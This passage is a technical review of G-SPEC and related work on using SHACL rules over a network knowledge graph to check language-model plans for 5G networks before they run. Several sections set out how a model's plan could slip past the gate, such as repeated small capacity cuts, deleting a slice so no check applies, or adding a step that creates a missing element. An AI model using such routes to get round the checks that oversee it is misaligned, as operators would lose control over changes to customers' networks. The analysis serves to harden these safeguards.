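Vijay and Ethiraj store their graph in Neo4j, a property-graph database, but write their rules in SHACL, which works on RDF. They do not explain how they convert the graph to RDF, and the conversion can lose facts that a rule needs.

Most of it is simple. A node becomes an RDF name, its label becomes a type, and each of its properties becomes a triple. Relationships are more difficult, because a relationship in Neo4j can have properties of its own. Path B might look like this:

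```
(gNB-1)-[:TRANSPORT {name: "B", capacity: 100}]->(UPF-2)
```

The usual way to represent a link with a capacity in RDF is to make the link a node, as the example network does with `ex:PathB`. The single triple `ex:gNB-1 ex:transport ex:UPF-2` would omit the capacity, so a rule could not check it. It would also merge parallel links, because two paths between the same elements would produce the same triple, and an RDF graph holds each triple only once. Timestamps on edges, which Vijay and Ethiraj's definition requires, need the same representation.

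Martins and colleagues convert each system's JSON output directly into RDF triples, without first building a property graph. Their software adds a mapping from the JSON field names to RDF names, so the systems that produce the data don't need to change.

### What a missing fact means

RDF has an open-world reading, in which a missing triple means only that the graph does not contain the fact. If the graph has no status for UPF-2, UPF-2 may be running or down. A closed-world reading treats missing facts as false. SHACL validation is close to closed-world in practice, because a check can use only the triples it receives.

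Vijay and Ethiraj publish a rule that every network function's status must be ACTIVE or STANDBY. SHACL tests only the status values it finds, so a UPF with no status passes. The rule also needs `sh:minCount 1`, which requires at least one value.

Whether a gate should treat a fact missing from the graph as false depends on the kind of fact. If an operator keeps a complete inventory, a UPF that does not appear in it probably does not exist, and the gate can refuse a plan that names it. This inference is unsafe for measurements. If the graph has no load figure for path B, the path may still be busy, so a cautious gate would wait for the figure or refuse a plan that uses that path.

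Language models can mistake an empty search result for evidence that a fault affects no one. Martins and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 access to the ordinary management interfaces and asked it which customers a set of alarms affected. It searched for identifiers that the records did not contain, got empty results and usually concluded that no customer was affected. It failed all 96 attempts, although the prompt included guidance on how to treat an empty result.

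### Choosing part of the graph

A national network has too many elements to put in a prompt, and checking all of them for every plan would be slow. Vijay and Ethiraj extract a subgraph by following links outward from the elements that the intent concerns. The subgraph had 12 nodes in a network of 450, and 48 in a synthetic network of 100,000.

They select part of the graph based on the intent, before the model has written a plan, so the plan may involve elements outside that part. This would be harmless if the rules then ran on the whole graph. Their pseudocode starts the check from the whole graph, but their analysis of the check's speed and memory use assumes a small local part.

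How much of the graph a program needs to check a rule depends on what the rule tests. The program needs only one node to check the status of UPF-2, but it needs every slice that uses path B to check the load on that path. Suppose S2 has already moved to path B and a plan now moves S1 there as well. If the selected part of the graph includes S1 and path B but leaves out S2, the program calculates a load of 60 Mbps and accepts the plan, although the true load would be 120 Mbps.

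This omission is easy to make because, in the example network, the triple for the path runs from the slice to path B, and no triple runs back. A search that starts at S1 and follows each property forwards reaches path B, UPF-2 and the base station, but never S2. GPT-4.1 had the same difficulty with the graph in *Semantic Network Management*. It found the affected services and searched outward from them, but missed the customers because the connecting product record points to the service, not the other way round.

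When nodes are missing from the graph, upper limits pass too easily because part of the load is not counted. This is more dangerous than the opposite error, where a rule that requires at least two working UPFs may fail although the second one exists.

Selecting by rule is therefore safer than selecting by distance. *Industrial Semantics-Aware Digital Twins* (2026) explains that SPARQL, the query language for RDF, has a CONSTRUCT form that returns its results as a new graph. A query for the capacity rule can fetch path B and every slice whose `usesPath` value is path B. Mabadeje describes a similar choice at a larger scale in Cisco's layered graph. An agent looking for configuration drift reads only the raw configuration files, while an agent checking whether traffic can get from one point to another may also need the layers that describe routing and forwarding.

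### Informing the model or refusing its plan

Researchers have mostly used such graphs for retrieval, giving the model facts before it answers. This can help on large networks. Martins and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol twice on each of 72 diagnostic tasks on a network with 2,720 cells. It solved every task with their graph, compared with 78% through the ordinary interfaces, and made about half as many data calls. On a network with 96 cells, the graph made almost no difference to accuracy (88% against 86%). The graph setup also used a different query language, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from stating the links explicitly.

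A model can misread or ignore even accurate facts from the graph, but a gate can check the model's plan against the same graph and reject it if they conflict. Vijay and Ethiraj use their graph to supply the prompt and then to check the plan.

NetInspector, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for conflicts between a new policy and existing ones. It is a retrieval design, although they call it a verifier. It stores the topology as a graph in which nodes record roles and group memberships, and links record capacity and delay. Separate lists hold access rules and bandwidth quotas. A state manager gives every change a version number and applies it completely or not at all, so queries never read a partial update.

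The model uses six tools instead of reading this store directly. They list the members of a group, find the shortest path between two points, list the security devices on a path, look up the access rule for a flow, look up a bandwidth quota, and test whether two time windows overlap. For example, if one policy adds a traffic monitor to a flow and another removes the monitor for a whole group, the model can check whether the flow belongs to the group and whether the two paths share any equipment. The model must call at least one tool before it answers, but it decides for itself whether the policies conflict.

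Zhang and colleagues tested five small models on 2,224 synthetic cases, 437 of which contained a conflict. The table lists the conflicts each model missed, then its false alarms.

| Model | Simple prompt | Network data in the prompt | With the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 146 / 11 | 87 / 72 | 66 / 56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 133 / 5 | 49 / 68 | 53 / 24 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 72 / 573 | 105 / 154 | 116 / 83 |
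| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 172 / 57 | 23 / 144 | 19 / 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 / 83 | 76 / 135 | 84 / 80 |

Zhang and colleagues put NetInspector's miss rate at about 3%, but the best model here missed 4% and the worst 27%. They also report an improvement of more than 30 percentage points for the system, and only Claude-Haiku-4.5 improved that much over its own simple prompt. Compared with putting the raw data in the prompt, the tools mainly reduced false alarms. Three of the five models missed slightly more conflicts with the tools.

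Even with accurate data, the model can also report false conflicts because the criterion in its prompt is wrong. Under that criterion, a conflict exists if a group's guaranteed minimum plus its maximum reaches the link's capacity. The prompt's example is a 40 Mbps minimum and a 60 Mbps cap on a 100 Mbps link. But a cap reserves no bandwidth, so the link can easily satisfy both limits if they apply to the same group.

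To save time, NetInspector first skips every existing policy that shares no entity with the new one. This removes about 90% of the comparisons, but a check against 100 existing policies still takes between 22 and 107 seconds, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that policies without a shared entity cannot conflict, but in one of their case studies, two flows with different endpoints meet at the same intermediate device, where a restriction on one also affects the other. Because the filter compares the names in the policies, it could also miss a conflict between a rule for one computer and a rule for the group that contains it, unless the system expands the group first. The tests measured the number of comparisons and the delay, but not how many conflicts the filter missed.

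NetInspector also compares policies only in pairs, a limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If three slices of 40 Mbps each share path B, any two fit within its 100 Mbps, but all three together need 120 Mbps. They suggest keeping a running total of the capacity already promised on each link. If the graph stored this total, an ordinary program could compare it with the link's capacity without using a language model.

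## Writing the rules

A gate compares a path's load with its capacity only if somebody has written a rule for that comparison. In G-SPEC, the design by Vijay and Ethiraj, a standard program called a SHACL processor applies the rules to the graph. Vijay and Ethiraj publish five of the rules in full. Each of the five gets at least one ordinary case wrong, although all are short and look correct.

### How a processor checks a graph

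W3C, the web standards organisation, published SHACL in 2017. A SHACL processor reads a data graph, which here describes the network, and a shapes graph, which holds the rules. It returns a validation report and leaves both graphs unchanged.

The shape below adapts the status rule in G-SPEC. It covers only UPFs, and it adds the minimum count that the original lacks.

```
ex:StatusShape a sh:NodeShape ;
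    sh:targetClass ex:UPFFunction ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:status ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:in ( ex:ACTIVE ex:STANDBY ) ] .
```

The target determines which nodes the processor checks. The standard calls these focus nodes, and in the example network they are UPF-1 and UPF-2. The processor follows the path `ex:status` from each focus node and collects the values it finds. It then tests the constraints, which require at least one value and require every value to be in the list.

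A target can also name a single node or select every node that has a certain property. A path can follow a property backwards or chain several properties, so a rule about a slice can test the status of the UPF that serves it.

If a plan shut down UPF-2, the report would include the following:

```
[ sh:conforms false ;
  sh:result [
      sh:focusNode ex:UPF-2 ;
      sh:resultPath ex:status ;
      sh:value ex:DOWN ;
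      sh:resultSeverity sh:Violation ] ] .
```

The results in a SHACL validation report identify the node, property and value at fault, which helps a model repair its plan. `sh:conforms` is true only if the report contains no results. A rule's author can set its severity to warning, but a warning still makes `sh:conforms` false, so a gate meant to accept plans that produce only warnings has to read the severity of each result.

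Ahmetaj, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2025), in *SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)*, need an exact definition of a pass because they prove properties of whole rule sets. They treat the rules as pairs (W, s), where W is a target and s is a shape. In slightly simplified notation, a graph passes if

N(W) ⊆ N(s) for every pair (W, s),

where N(W) is the set of nodes that the target selects and N(s) is the set of nodes that satisfy the shape. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a rule that selects no nodes always passes. Several of the errors below come down to this.

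The example uses only SHACL Core, the part of the language that every processor must support. Core can count values, compare them with a list, a type or a limit, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". It cannot add numbers, so an author who needs a sum can embed a SPARQL query. The processor substitutes each focus node for the variable `$this` and counts every row the query returns as one violation, so the query has to search for violations.

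The node passes if the query returns no rows, even when missing data or a mistake in the query caused the empty result. A processor that supports only Core ignores embedded queries, which the standard permits.

### Why SHACL and not Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used program that checks requests, usually in JSON, against written policies. Vijay and Ethiraj considered it but chose SHACL because, they say, OPA has no native way to traverse a graph. They need graph traversal for dependencies that span several links, such as the chain from an AMF through a base station to a UPF.

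This overstates the difference, since OPA's policy language has a built-in function, `graph.reachable`, that finds every node reachable from a starting point. The published rules also never go more than one step from the focus node, so OPA could have evaluated most of them easily. SHACL remains a reasonable choice because paths are part of the language and its report has a standard format, but the data still has to be converted from Neo4j.

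### Whether inheritance keeps the rule set small

G-SPEC has 88 rules: 47 on topology, 23 on resources and 18 on state. Vijay and Ethiraj also describe a rule against stale data and a limit on the size of a change. Neither fits their definition of the resource or state group, so it is unclear whether the total includes them.

They acknowledge that operators may have more than 10,000 automation rules, and that rewriting these as 10,000 shapes would achieve little. They use class inheritance to reduce the number of shapes needed. A shape that targets 3GPP's general class ManagedFunction also applies to its subclasses, such as AMFs, SMFs and UPFs, and to each vendor's own version of them. They report that 88 shapes were enough for a network of 450 nodes, where scripts would have needed at least 450 rules, and conclude that inheritance cut the number of rules by a factor of five.

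The mechanism works only if the data graph contains the class hierarchy, which W3C's standard requires as triples such as `ex:UPFFunction rdfs:subClassOf ex:NetworkFunction`. The example network has no such triples, so a rule that targets `ex:NetworkFunction` selects nothing and passes every plan. Two of the five published rules use this target. The triples are particularly likely to be missing when a system extracts a small part of the graph for each check, as G-SPEC does, because a search that follows links between network elements can miss facts about classes.

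The comparison with scripts is weaker because the 450 scripted rules are hypothetical. The figure assumes one rule per node, but scripts can also loop over groups of similar devices. Under the same assumption, the same 88 shapes would count as a reduction by a factor of more than 1,100 for a network of 100,000 nodes.

The number of rules depends mostly on how many kinds of element and requirement there are. Adding a new interface requires new rules, but adding a thousand base stations of a familiar type does not. More than half of G-SPEC's rules concern topology, and many of these presumably apply to only one interface each, so inheritance cannot reduce their number much.

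SHACL also does not let a subclass make an exception to a rule it inherits. Suppose one vendor's UPF reports a third status, DRAINING, while it hands its sessions over to another UPF. The general status rule rejects that value. A shape for that vendor's class can add requirements but cannot remove the general one, because the processor combines the results of all shapes that select a node. Somebody has to edit the general rule and then check that the change is safe for every other class.

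Martins and colleagues have better evidence that reuse keeps a rule set manageable. TIO-SHACL covers an intent vocabulary with 72 functions. They wrote a single constraint that checks the number of arguments each function receives against the number the vocabulary permits. A correction to it applies to all 72 functions, and a new function needs only new parameters. A rule on network links could work the same way if it read the permitted connections from a table.

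None of this shows whether the 88 rules cover the changes that could harm the network. Vijay and Ethiraj counted violations of their own rules, and they acknowledge that failures outside those rules remain a risk.

### A rule that forbids a normal link

The published topology rule is meant to prevent a direct connection between an AMF and a UPF. It selects every AMF, follows `ex:connectedTo` and applies `sh:node ex:SMFShape`, so everything an AMF connects to must satisfy the shape for SMFs.

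In the example network, AMF-1 connects to SMF-1 and also to the base station gNB-1, because every AMF needs a base station connection to register phones. A base station is not an SMF, so the processor reports a violation before anybody has proposed a plan. The error message, "AMF cannot connect directly to UPF", is also misleading, because a model that received it as feedback would try to remove a link that does not exist.

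G-SPEC completed most of its test tasks, so either the rule that actually ran must have been different, or the graph must record links to base stations under another property.

A second possibility is that `ex:SMFShape`, whose definition the paper leaves out, identifies SMFs only through its target. When one shape refers to another with `sh:node`, W3C's standard requires the processor to ignore the referenced shape's target and test only its constraints. If those constraints do not check the type, a UPF could pass as an SMF, and the rule would permit the link it should prevent.

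The direction of the triple matters too. In the attempt that Vijay and Ethiraj describe, the agent tried to connect a UPF to an AMF. If the graph stored this as `ex:UPF-1 ex:connectedTo ex:AMF-1`, a search that starts from the AMF and runs forwards would miss it. The version below looks in both directions and excludes only UPFs:

```
ex:NoUPFShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:AMFFunction ;
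    sh:property [
        sh:path [ sh:alternativePath (
            ex:connectedTo
            [ sh:inversePath ex:connectedTo ] ) ] ;
        sh:not [ sh:class ex:UPFFunction ] ] .
```

The unchanged example network passes this rule, and a link between AMF-1 and either UPF fails it, regardless of the link's direction in the plan. A plan could still pass if it connected the AMF to a new element without a type, because the rule excludes UPFs and nothing in the graph identifies the new element as one.

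A list of permitted neighbours closes this gap. Martins and colleagues made the same choice when specifying what an intent may contain. They listed the permitted types because a list of forbidden ones needs an update whenever somebody adds a type. However, a list of permitted neighbours has to be complete. An AMF also connects to the subscriber database and several other core functions, and if the list omits one of them, the gate rejects a legitimate plan. Wrongly rejecting a plan is usually better than wrongly accepting one, since an engineer will notice the rejection and correct the list.

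### A limit on each slice and a limit on the path

The published resource rule limits the bandwidth of each slice to 100 Mbps. S1 and S2 both pass, even when a plan moves both of them to path B and overloads it, because the rule's focus nodes are slices and neither slice exceeds the limit.

To catch this, a rule has to start from the path and add up the slices that use it:

```
ex:PathLoadShape a sh:NodeShape ;
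    sh:targetClass ex:TransportPath ;
    sh:sparql [
        sh:message "Load {?load} exceeds {?cap} Mbps" ;
        sh:prefixes ex: ;
        sh:select """
            SELECT $this ?cap (SUM(?bw) AS ?load)
            WHERE {
                $this ex:capacityMbps ?cap .
                ?slice ex:usesPath $this ;
                       ex:allocatedBandwidth ?bw .
            }
            GROUP BY $this ?cap
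            HAVING (SUM(?bw) > ?cap)
        """ ] .
```

The query adds up the bandwidths of all slices on the path and returns a row only if the sum exceeds the path's capacity. With S1 alone on path B, the sum is 60 Mbps and the query returns nothing. With both slices, it returns one row, and the processor reports a violation at path B with the message "Load 120 exceeds 100 Mbps".

Adding `DISTINCT` to avoid counting a slice twice would break this rule, because `SUM(DISTINCT ?bw)` removes duplicate numbers, not duplicate slices. The two values of 60 would count once, and the overloaded path would pass.

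Missing or badly stored data can also break the rule. If the graph has no bandwidth value for S2, S2 adds nothing to the sum. If the graph has no capacity value for path B, the query cannot match and returns no row. If the graph stores S2's bandwidth as text instead of a number, SPARQL cannot compute the sum. The test then ends in an error and the row drops out of the results, so one value of the wrong type disables the rule for the whole path.

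W3C notes that a SHACL Core limit such as `sh:maxInclusive` reports a violation when it cannot compare the values, whereas a plain SPARQL query silently returns nothing. The load rule therefore needs accompanying Core rules that require every path to have exactly one capacity and every slice exactly one bandwidth, and require these values to be numbers.

### A limit on change that resets every time

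Vijay and Ethiraj also want to limit the damage a single plan can do, whether it results from model error or an attack. They say the gate rejects any plan that reduces total slice capacity by more than 20% in one "epoch", a period they do not define. The published shape instead tests each slice separately and requires the property `ex:plannedCapacity` to be between 80 and 120.

These numbers make sense only as percentages of the current capacity. If the property held megabits per second, the rule would reject every plan for a slice of 60 Mbps but allow a cut from 1,000 Mbps to 100 Mbps. So another program must calculate the percentage and write it into the graph before the check. The rule cannot verify the percentage, because the test does not include the previous capacity.

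This reflects a general limit of SHACL, which validates one graph at a time. *From RDF Graph Validation to RDF Dataset Validation with SHACL-DS* (Chiem Dao and Debruyne, 2025) describes the usual workarounds for rules that involve several graphs. Merging the graphs loses the origin of each triple, so a slice would have two bandwidths and no sign of which was the old one. Preparing the data with a separate program keeps the values apart but hides part of the rule in code. The paper's extension, SHACL-DS, validates a set of named graphs together. Until processors support something like it, the simplest solution is to give the old and new values differently named properties.

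Even with correct percentages, small cuts add up. Each cut of 20% leaves 80% of what was there before, so four of them leave

0.8⁴ = 0.4096,

or about 41% of the original capacity. S1 would go from 60 Mbps to 48, then 38.4, 30.7 and 24.6, and every step would pass. If the program compares each action with the one before it, all four cuts could be in the same plan.

Deleting the slice is an even easier way to get past the check. The target selects all slices in the graph that the gate is checking, so the processor finds no focus node for a deleted slice and reports no violation.

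Both problems have the same solution, which is to check a list of slices that exists independently of the plan:

```
ex:ContractShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetNode ex:S1 , ex:S2 ;
    sh:class ex:NetworkSlice ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:allocatedBandwidth ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:minInclusive 48 ] .
```

The nodes in `sh:targetNode` do not have to exist in the data graph, so if a plan deletes S1, the processor still checks it and reports violations because S1 is not a slice and has no bandwidth. The minimum of 48 Mbps is 80% of the 60 Mbps in the customer's contract and stays the same after each change, so the first cut passes and the second fails.

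A program can generate the list and the limits from the contracts. When a customer leaves, somebody has to take the customer's slice off the list before an agent can delete the slice. The extra step is reasonable because the deletion removes a customer's service.

### A freshness rule that passes stale data

A gate that relies on old data may approve a plan for a network that has since changed. The freshness rule in G-SPEC is supposed to reject any network function whose last update is more than 15 seconds old. Its query subtracts the function's timestamp from the current time with `now() - ?timestamp` and returns the function if the result exceeds 15 seconds.

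A function without a timestamp does not match the query, so it passes. This is the worst case to miss, because the gate has the least information about a function that has never reported anything.

A function with an old timestamp may also pass, depending on the software. W3C's SPARQL 1.1 standard defines subtraction only for numbers. It defines "greater than" for numbers, text, true-or-false values and points in time, but not for durations. An engine that implements only the standard therefore produces an error at the subtraction and leaves the age without a value. The comparison then fails too, the query drops the row, and the processor reports no violation, however old the data is.

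Andy Seaborne, an editor of the standard, wrote on a W3C mailing list that the working group had considered date arithmetic and decided not to require it. Engines may add it, and some do. Debian's *test_sparql_datetime.py*, a test file for the Python library RDFLib, includes cases that subtract one point in time from another.

An engine that can subtract may still be unable to compare the result with the rule's limit. The documentation for QLever, another SPARQL engine, describes comparisons between two `dayTimeDuration` values, but the limit in the published rule has the more general type `duration`.

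W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language*, the draft of the next version, still lets engines return a value where the standard specifies an error. Two engines that conform to the standard can therefore give opposite answers about the same stale graph.

The published query also uses the prefixes `ex:` and `xsd:` without declaring them. Vijay and Ethiraj may have omitted them to save space, as W3C does in some of its own examples. If the declarations are missing from the real file too, a strict processor cannot parse the query and has to report a failure.

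All of this is avoidable, because comparing two points in time is a standard operation and Core can do it. Just before each check, the gate calculates the earliest acceptable time and writes it into the rule. At 09:00:20, with a limit of 15 seconds, the rule would be:

```
ex:FreshShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:NetworkFunction ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:lastUpdated ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
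        sh:datatype xsd:dateTime ;
        sh:minInclusive
            "2026-12-05T09:00:05Z"^^xsd:dateTime ] .
```

If the graph contains the class hierarchy, UPF-2 now fails because its last update was at 09:00:00. Any function with no timestamp, or with one the processor cannot read, also fails.

### Testing the rules

Vijay and Ethiraj state that they assume the rules are correct, and they suggest formal verification as future work. Simple tests would have found the errors in the published rules. The error in the topology rule shows up on the unchanged example network, and the error in the limit on change shows up on a copy of that network without S1.

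Every rule needs at least one test graph that should pass and one that should fail, because a rule that refuses everything gives the right result on every failing graph, and a rule that selects no nodes gives the right result on every passing one. Martins and colleagues tested TIO-SHACL this way.

A failing test should also specify which violation it expects. If a test of the published topology rule added a link from AMF-1 to UPF-1, the processor would correctly report a violation. But it would also report one without the link, because of the base station. A test that only checked for `sh:conforms false` would pass in both cases. Each failing graph should therefore differ from a passing one by a single fact.

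The tests become more useful as the rules age. When the TM Forum publishes a new version of its vocabulary, Martins and colleagues can run the old tests against it to see which shapes need work, instead of comparing the two specifications by hand. Operators could do the same after upgrading equipment or changing the graph's schema. If somebody renames `ex:usesPath`, the load rule stops matching anything and passes every plan, and only a failing test will reveal the problem.

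Tests on small graphs do not show whether a rule selects any nodes in the production graph. A validation report with `sh:conforms true` does not include the number of nodes checked, so a rule with a misspelt target class gives the same result as a rule whose nodes all conform. An operator can run each target as a separate query on the production graph and investigate any rule that selects nothing.

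### Refusing when the check itself fails

A processor can also fail to complete a check, for example because it runs out of memory or cannot parse a query. W3C distinguishes such a failure from a violation, which appears in the report. Each processor signals failures in its own way, perhaps with an error message or an exit code.

The pseudocode for G-SPEC rejects a plan if the list of violations is not empty. It has no branch for a check that fails to complete, so if the software around the processor turned that failure into an empty list, the plan would go ahead. A gate should accept a plan only after receiving a complete report with `sh:conforms true`, and reject it otherwise, including after a timeout.

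Mistakes in the rules do not always cause a failure. If a shape breaks SHACL's syntax rules, the result is undefined. The standard recommends that the processor report a failure, but does not require it to check for such mistakes. It also provides a set of shapes for checking other shapes, which an operator can run whenever somebody edits a rule. These do not catch everything. A misspelt constraint such as `sh:minCuont` is legal RDF, and a processor can ignore it.

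One easy safeguard is to test the processor each time the gate starts, using a graph that is known to violate every rule. If the report omits any of the violations, the gate stays closed. This would catch a processor that ignores embedded queries or cannot subtract dates.

### Three engines, 32 disagreements

Martins and colleagues ran TIO-SHACL on the SHACL processors pySHACL, TopBraid and Apache Jena. They found 32 disagreements in the first comparison. In each, Jena reported violations in a test file that was supposed to be valid, while the other two accepted it.

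They attribute this to VocabularyUsageShape, a shape built into Jena that requires an explicit type for every function argument. The other two processors accept arguments without one. This explanation is a little odd, because under the standard, results come only from shapes that the user supplies, and the name closely resembles that of one of TIO-SHACL's own rules, the check for misspelt vocabulary. It seems at least as likely that the processors evaluated the same rule differently.

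Martins and colleagues resolved the disagreements by adding explicit types to 36 test files. They report full agreement since then, verified on 37 files covering functions and related operators. Changing the tests was reasonable, since explicit types are good practice. But the processors still differ, so an intent without explicit types would presumably still pass on two of them and fail on the third.

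All 32 errors were on the safe side, because they would have made a gate refuse something valid. Another setting they mention could cause the opposite error. Some processors can infer new facts before they check a graph. If the ontology declares that the value of `ex:servedBy` is always a UPF, and a plan moves S1 to an invented UPF-9, the processor infers from the plan itself that UPF-9 is a UPF. A rule that requires S1's server to be a UPF then passes. Martins and colleagues had to turn inference off in pySHACL because it assigned wrong classes in this way. A rule that also requires the server to have a status would still catch UPF-9, because inference does not add one.

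An operator should therefore test the rules on the exact processor, version and settings that the gate uses. It could also run two processors and refuse any plan on which they disagree. With TIO-SHACL's rules, Jena took about 1.0 seconds per file on average, TopBraid 1.3 and pySHACL 4.3. Running the two faster ones would take a little over two seconds, which is fast enough for the management layer. However, two processors can miss the same violation, and neither would catch a slice that the rules omit.

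In July, W3C (2026) published a working draft that extends the SPARQL part of SHACL. Among other things, it adds rules that infer new facts and work together with shapes. Because inference affected the types in pySHACL, operators who adopt the extension will need to rerun their failing tests.

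## Testing a plan on a copy of the graph

The rules in the previous section describe a network's current state, but to judge a plan, a gate has to apply them to the state the plan would produce. G-SPEC does this on a hypothetical graph, a copy of the knowledge graph on which a program carries out the plan's actions one at a time. If the result breaks a rule, the gate discards the copy and the real network remains unchanged.

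### The algorithm

Vijay and Ethiraj publish the procedure as pseudocode, which comes down to this:

```
part        = select(graph, intent)
plan, trace = model(part, intent)

copy = graph
for action in plan:
    copy = simulate(copy, action)
    if violations(copy, rules):
        refuse the plan, return the violations
    if targets(action) not all in copy:
        refuse the plan, return "entity not in graph"

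for action in plan:
    execute(action)
    graph = simulate(graph, action)
    log(action, trace, time)
```

The first two lines select the part of the graph that concerns the intent and prompt the model for a plan and a trace of its reasoning. The middle loop is the gate, which runs each action on the result of the previous ones. After each action, a SHACL processor checks the rules, and the program then tests whether the graph contains every element named in the action. The last loop sends the actions to the network's management software, updates the graph and writes the log.

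The gate refuses the whole plan if any step fails. This is sensible because the steps usually depend on each other. If a plan disconnects S1 from UPF-1 and then connects it to UPF-2, running only the first half would leave the customer without service. The disadvantage is that the gate stops at the first bad step, so the model receives no feedback on later problems until the next round.

The execution loop has no such protection and no branch for a failed command. If the management software rejects the second action, the loop carries on and reports success, even though the real network has only part of the plan applied. A reply of "success" is also weak evidence that an action took effect, because *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* mentions an earlier finding that a control request can return success when the base station never applied it. The loop should therefore stop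 unless a measurement confirms each action.

It also needs a way to undo the earlier steps. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (Zilberman, Krief and colleagues, 2026) notes that production systems usually make changes through NETCONF, a configuration protocol with built-in rollback.

The log also omits refused plans, because the gate returns before the logging line when it refuses one. An operator who wants to know how often the model proposes something dangerous, or what it tried before it found a plan that passed, has to log the refusals too.

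Vijay and Ethiraj do not define `simulate`. Somebody has to write down which facts each type of action adds and removes, and the gate can catch only the effects on that list. For example, if the simulation treats an AMF restart as one action that ends with the AMF running, the copy is identical to the original and every rule passes. If it treats the restart as a stop followed by a start, the copy violates the status rule after the stop.

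### Moving one slice

In the example network, UPF-1 serves both slices, and path B, which leads to UPF-2, is empty. A plan to move S1 has two steps:

1. Put S1 on path B.
2. Switch S1 from UPF-1 to UPF-2.

This example assumes that the load rule for paths is in force. After step 1, path B carries 60 of its 100 Mbps, so the copy passes. S1 and path B are also both in the graph. After step 2, the load is the same and UPF-2 is active, so the gate accepts the plan and the execution loop carries it out.

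If S2 is already on path B, step 1 fails with the message "Load 120 exceeds 100 Mbps", and the gate refuses the plan without simulating step 2. A check of the plan's text alone would miss this overload, because it depends on where S2 was placed earlier.

### Testing whether an element exists

Vijay and Ethiraj also define the gate with a formula. An action a passes if

G′ ⊨ P and targets(a) ⊆ V,

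where G′ is the copy after the action, P is the set of rules, ⊨ means "satisfies", and V is the set of elements in the original graph. The pseudocode differs from this. It looks for the targets in the copy, after it has simulated the action.

Suppose the model's plan moves S1 to UPF-9, which does not exist. The simulation adds the triple `ex:S1 ex:servedBy ex:UPF-9`. In RDF, a graph's nodes are those that appear in its triples, which is also how Ahmetaj and colleagues define them, so adding the triple creates a node for the missing UPF, and the test finds it. In Neo4j, `MERGE` also creates a missing node, but `MATCH` finds nothing and leaves the graph unchanged.

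The code that Vijay and Ethiraj ran probably follows the formula. They report that it caught a plan to use a decommissioned base station by comparing the station's identifier with the active graph. But anyone who implements the pseudocode on an RDF store would not have this protection.

The formula is too strict in a different way. A plan might start a new UPF-3 and then move S1 to it. UPF-3 is not in the original graph, so the second step fails although the plan is fine. The better time for the test is just before the gate simulates each action:

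targets(a_i) ⊆ T(G_{i−1}).

Here G_{i−1} is the copy produced by the earlier actions, and T(G) is the set of elements with a declared type. UPF-3 passes because step 1 created it, and UPF-9 fails. The type matters because a decommissioned base station can remain in a neighbour's `connectedTo` triple long after its own record has been removed.

Only dedicated actions should be able to create elements, and they should be limited to elements that software can create. Otherwise, a model that receives the message "entity not in graph" can get past it by adding a step that creates the entity. Such a step makes sense for a UPF that runs on a server, but not for a base station on a roof.

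### When the network is already broken

Suppose UPF-1 fails and the graph records its status as DOWN. The obvious repair is to move S1 to UPF-2. But UPF-1 is still down after each step, so the graph still violates the status rule and the gate rejects the plan. During a failure, the gate therefore blocks any repair whose first action doesn't clear every violation in the graph.

The pseudocode does not check whether the original graph satisfies the rules. G-SPEC still resolved most of its test scenarios, which included link failures, so those faults presumably did not appear as rule violations in its graph.

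Database researchers have long studied this problem. *Inconsistency-tolerant Integrity Checking* (Decker and Martinenghi, 2011) points out that few databases are free of rule violations. Violations can arise when someone adds a rule without checking the old data, switches the checks off to load a backup, or merges two databases. The paper gives the example of a table of books with a rule that an ISBN cannot have two titles. If one ISBN already has two, a program that checks the whole table after every change will refuse to add an unrelated book. A gate has the same problem when an operator introduces a new rule that some old equipment breaks.

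They propose to split each rule into cases, one for each thing it applies to, and to accept a change if every case that held before still holds afterwards. In SHACL, a case is roughly a rule together with a focus node. The gate validates the graph before the plan as well as after each action, and accepts the result of action i only if

viol(G_i) ⊆ viol(G_0),

where viol(G) is the set of pairs of rule and node that are in violation, and G_0 is the graph before the plan. With this test, the gate lets S1 move to UPF-2, because UPF-1's failure is an old violation. If the plan moves S2 to path B as well, the overload there is new and the gate refuses. The operator can rescue one slice this way but not both, which is correct.

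The comparison also makes some rules weaker. Suppose that UPF-2 is the one that has failed and UPF-1 is fine. A plan moves S1 to UPF-2 anyway. The status rule reports UPF-2 before and after, so nothing is new, and the gate sends a healthy slice to a dead UPF. The rule prevented this earlier only because it refused every plan. The operator needs a rule that belongs to the slice:

```
ex:ServedShape a sh:NodeShape ;
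    sh:targetClass ex:NetworkSlice ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ( ex:servedBy ex:status ) ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:in ( ex:ACTIVE ) ] .
```

The path leads from a slice to its UPF and then to that UPF's status. S1 passes before the move and fails after it, so the violation is new.

Old data cause a similar problem. If UPF-2's record was already stale before the plan, the freshness rule produces no new violation, and the plan can rely on the stale record. The gate should therefore apply the freshness rule to every element the plan uses, without comparing the results with those from before the plan.

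A plan can make an existing violation of a numeric limit worse without adding a new violation. If path B is already overloaded at 120 Mbps and a plan adds another 60, the same rule fails at the same node before and after, so the comparison shows no change. Comparing the values in the two reports would catch this, but the gate would then also refuse a plan that reduces the load from 180 to 120 Mbps, because the value has changed. The gate has to compare the size of the overload and refuse the plan only if the overload grows.

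Validating the graph twice takes longer, although the gate can reuse the first report until the graph changes. Decker and Martinenghi explain in *Don't go gaga with GIGO* (2024) that a program can often avoid the simulation by working out a simpler test for the current data. For the move to path B, it only needs to check that the present load plus 60 Mbps is at most 100 Mbps. However, somebody has to derive a test for every combination of action and rule, and Decker and Martinenghi show that some of these tests are valid only if the data contain no violations at the start.

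### Checking after every step or only at the end

An operator might reasonably want a rule that a slice uses path B if and only if UPF-2 serves it. The plan for S1 satisfies this rule once both steps are done but breaks it after only one, so a gate that checks after every step rejects the plan whichever step comes first.

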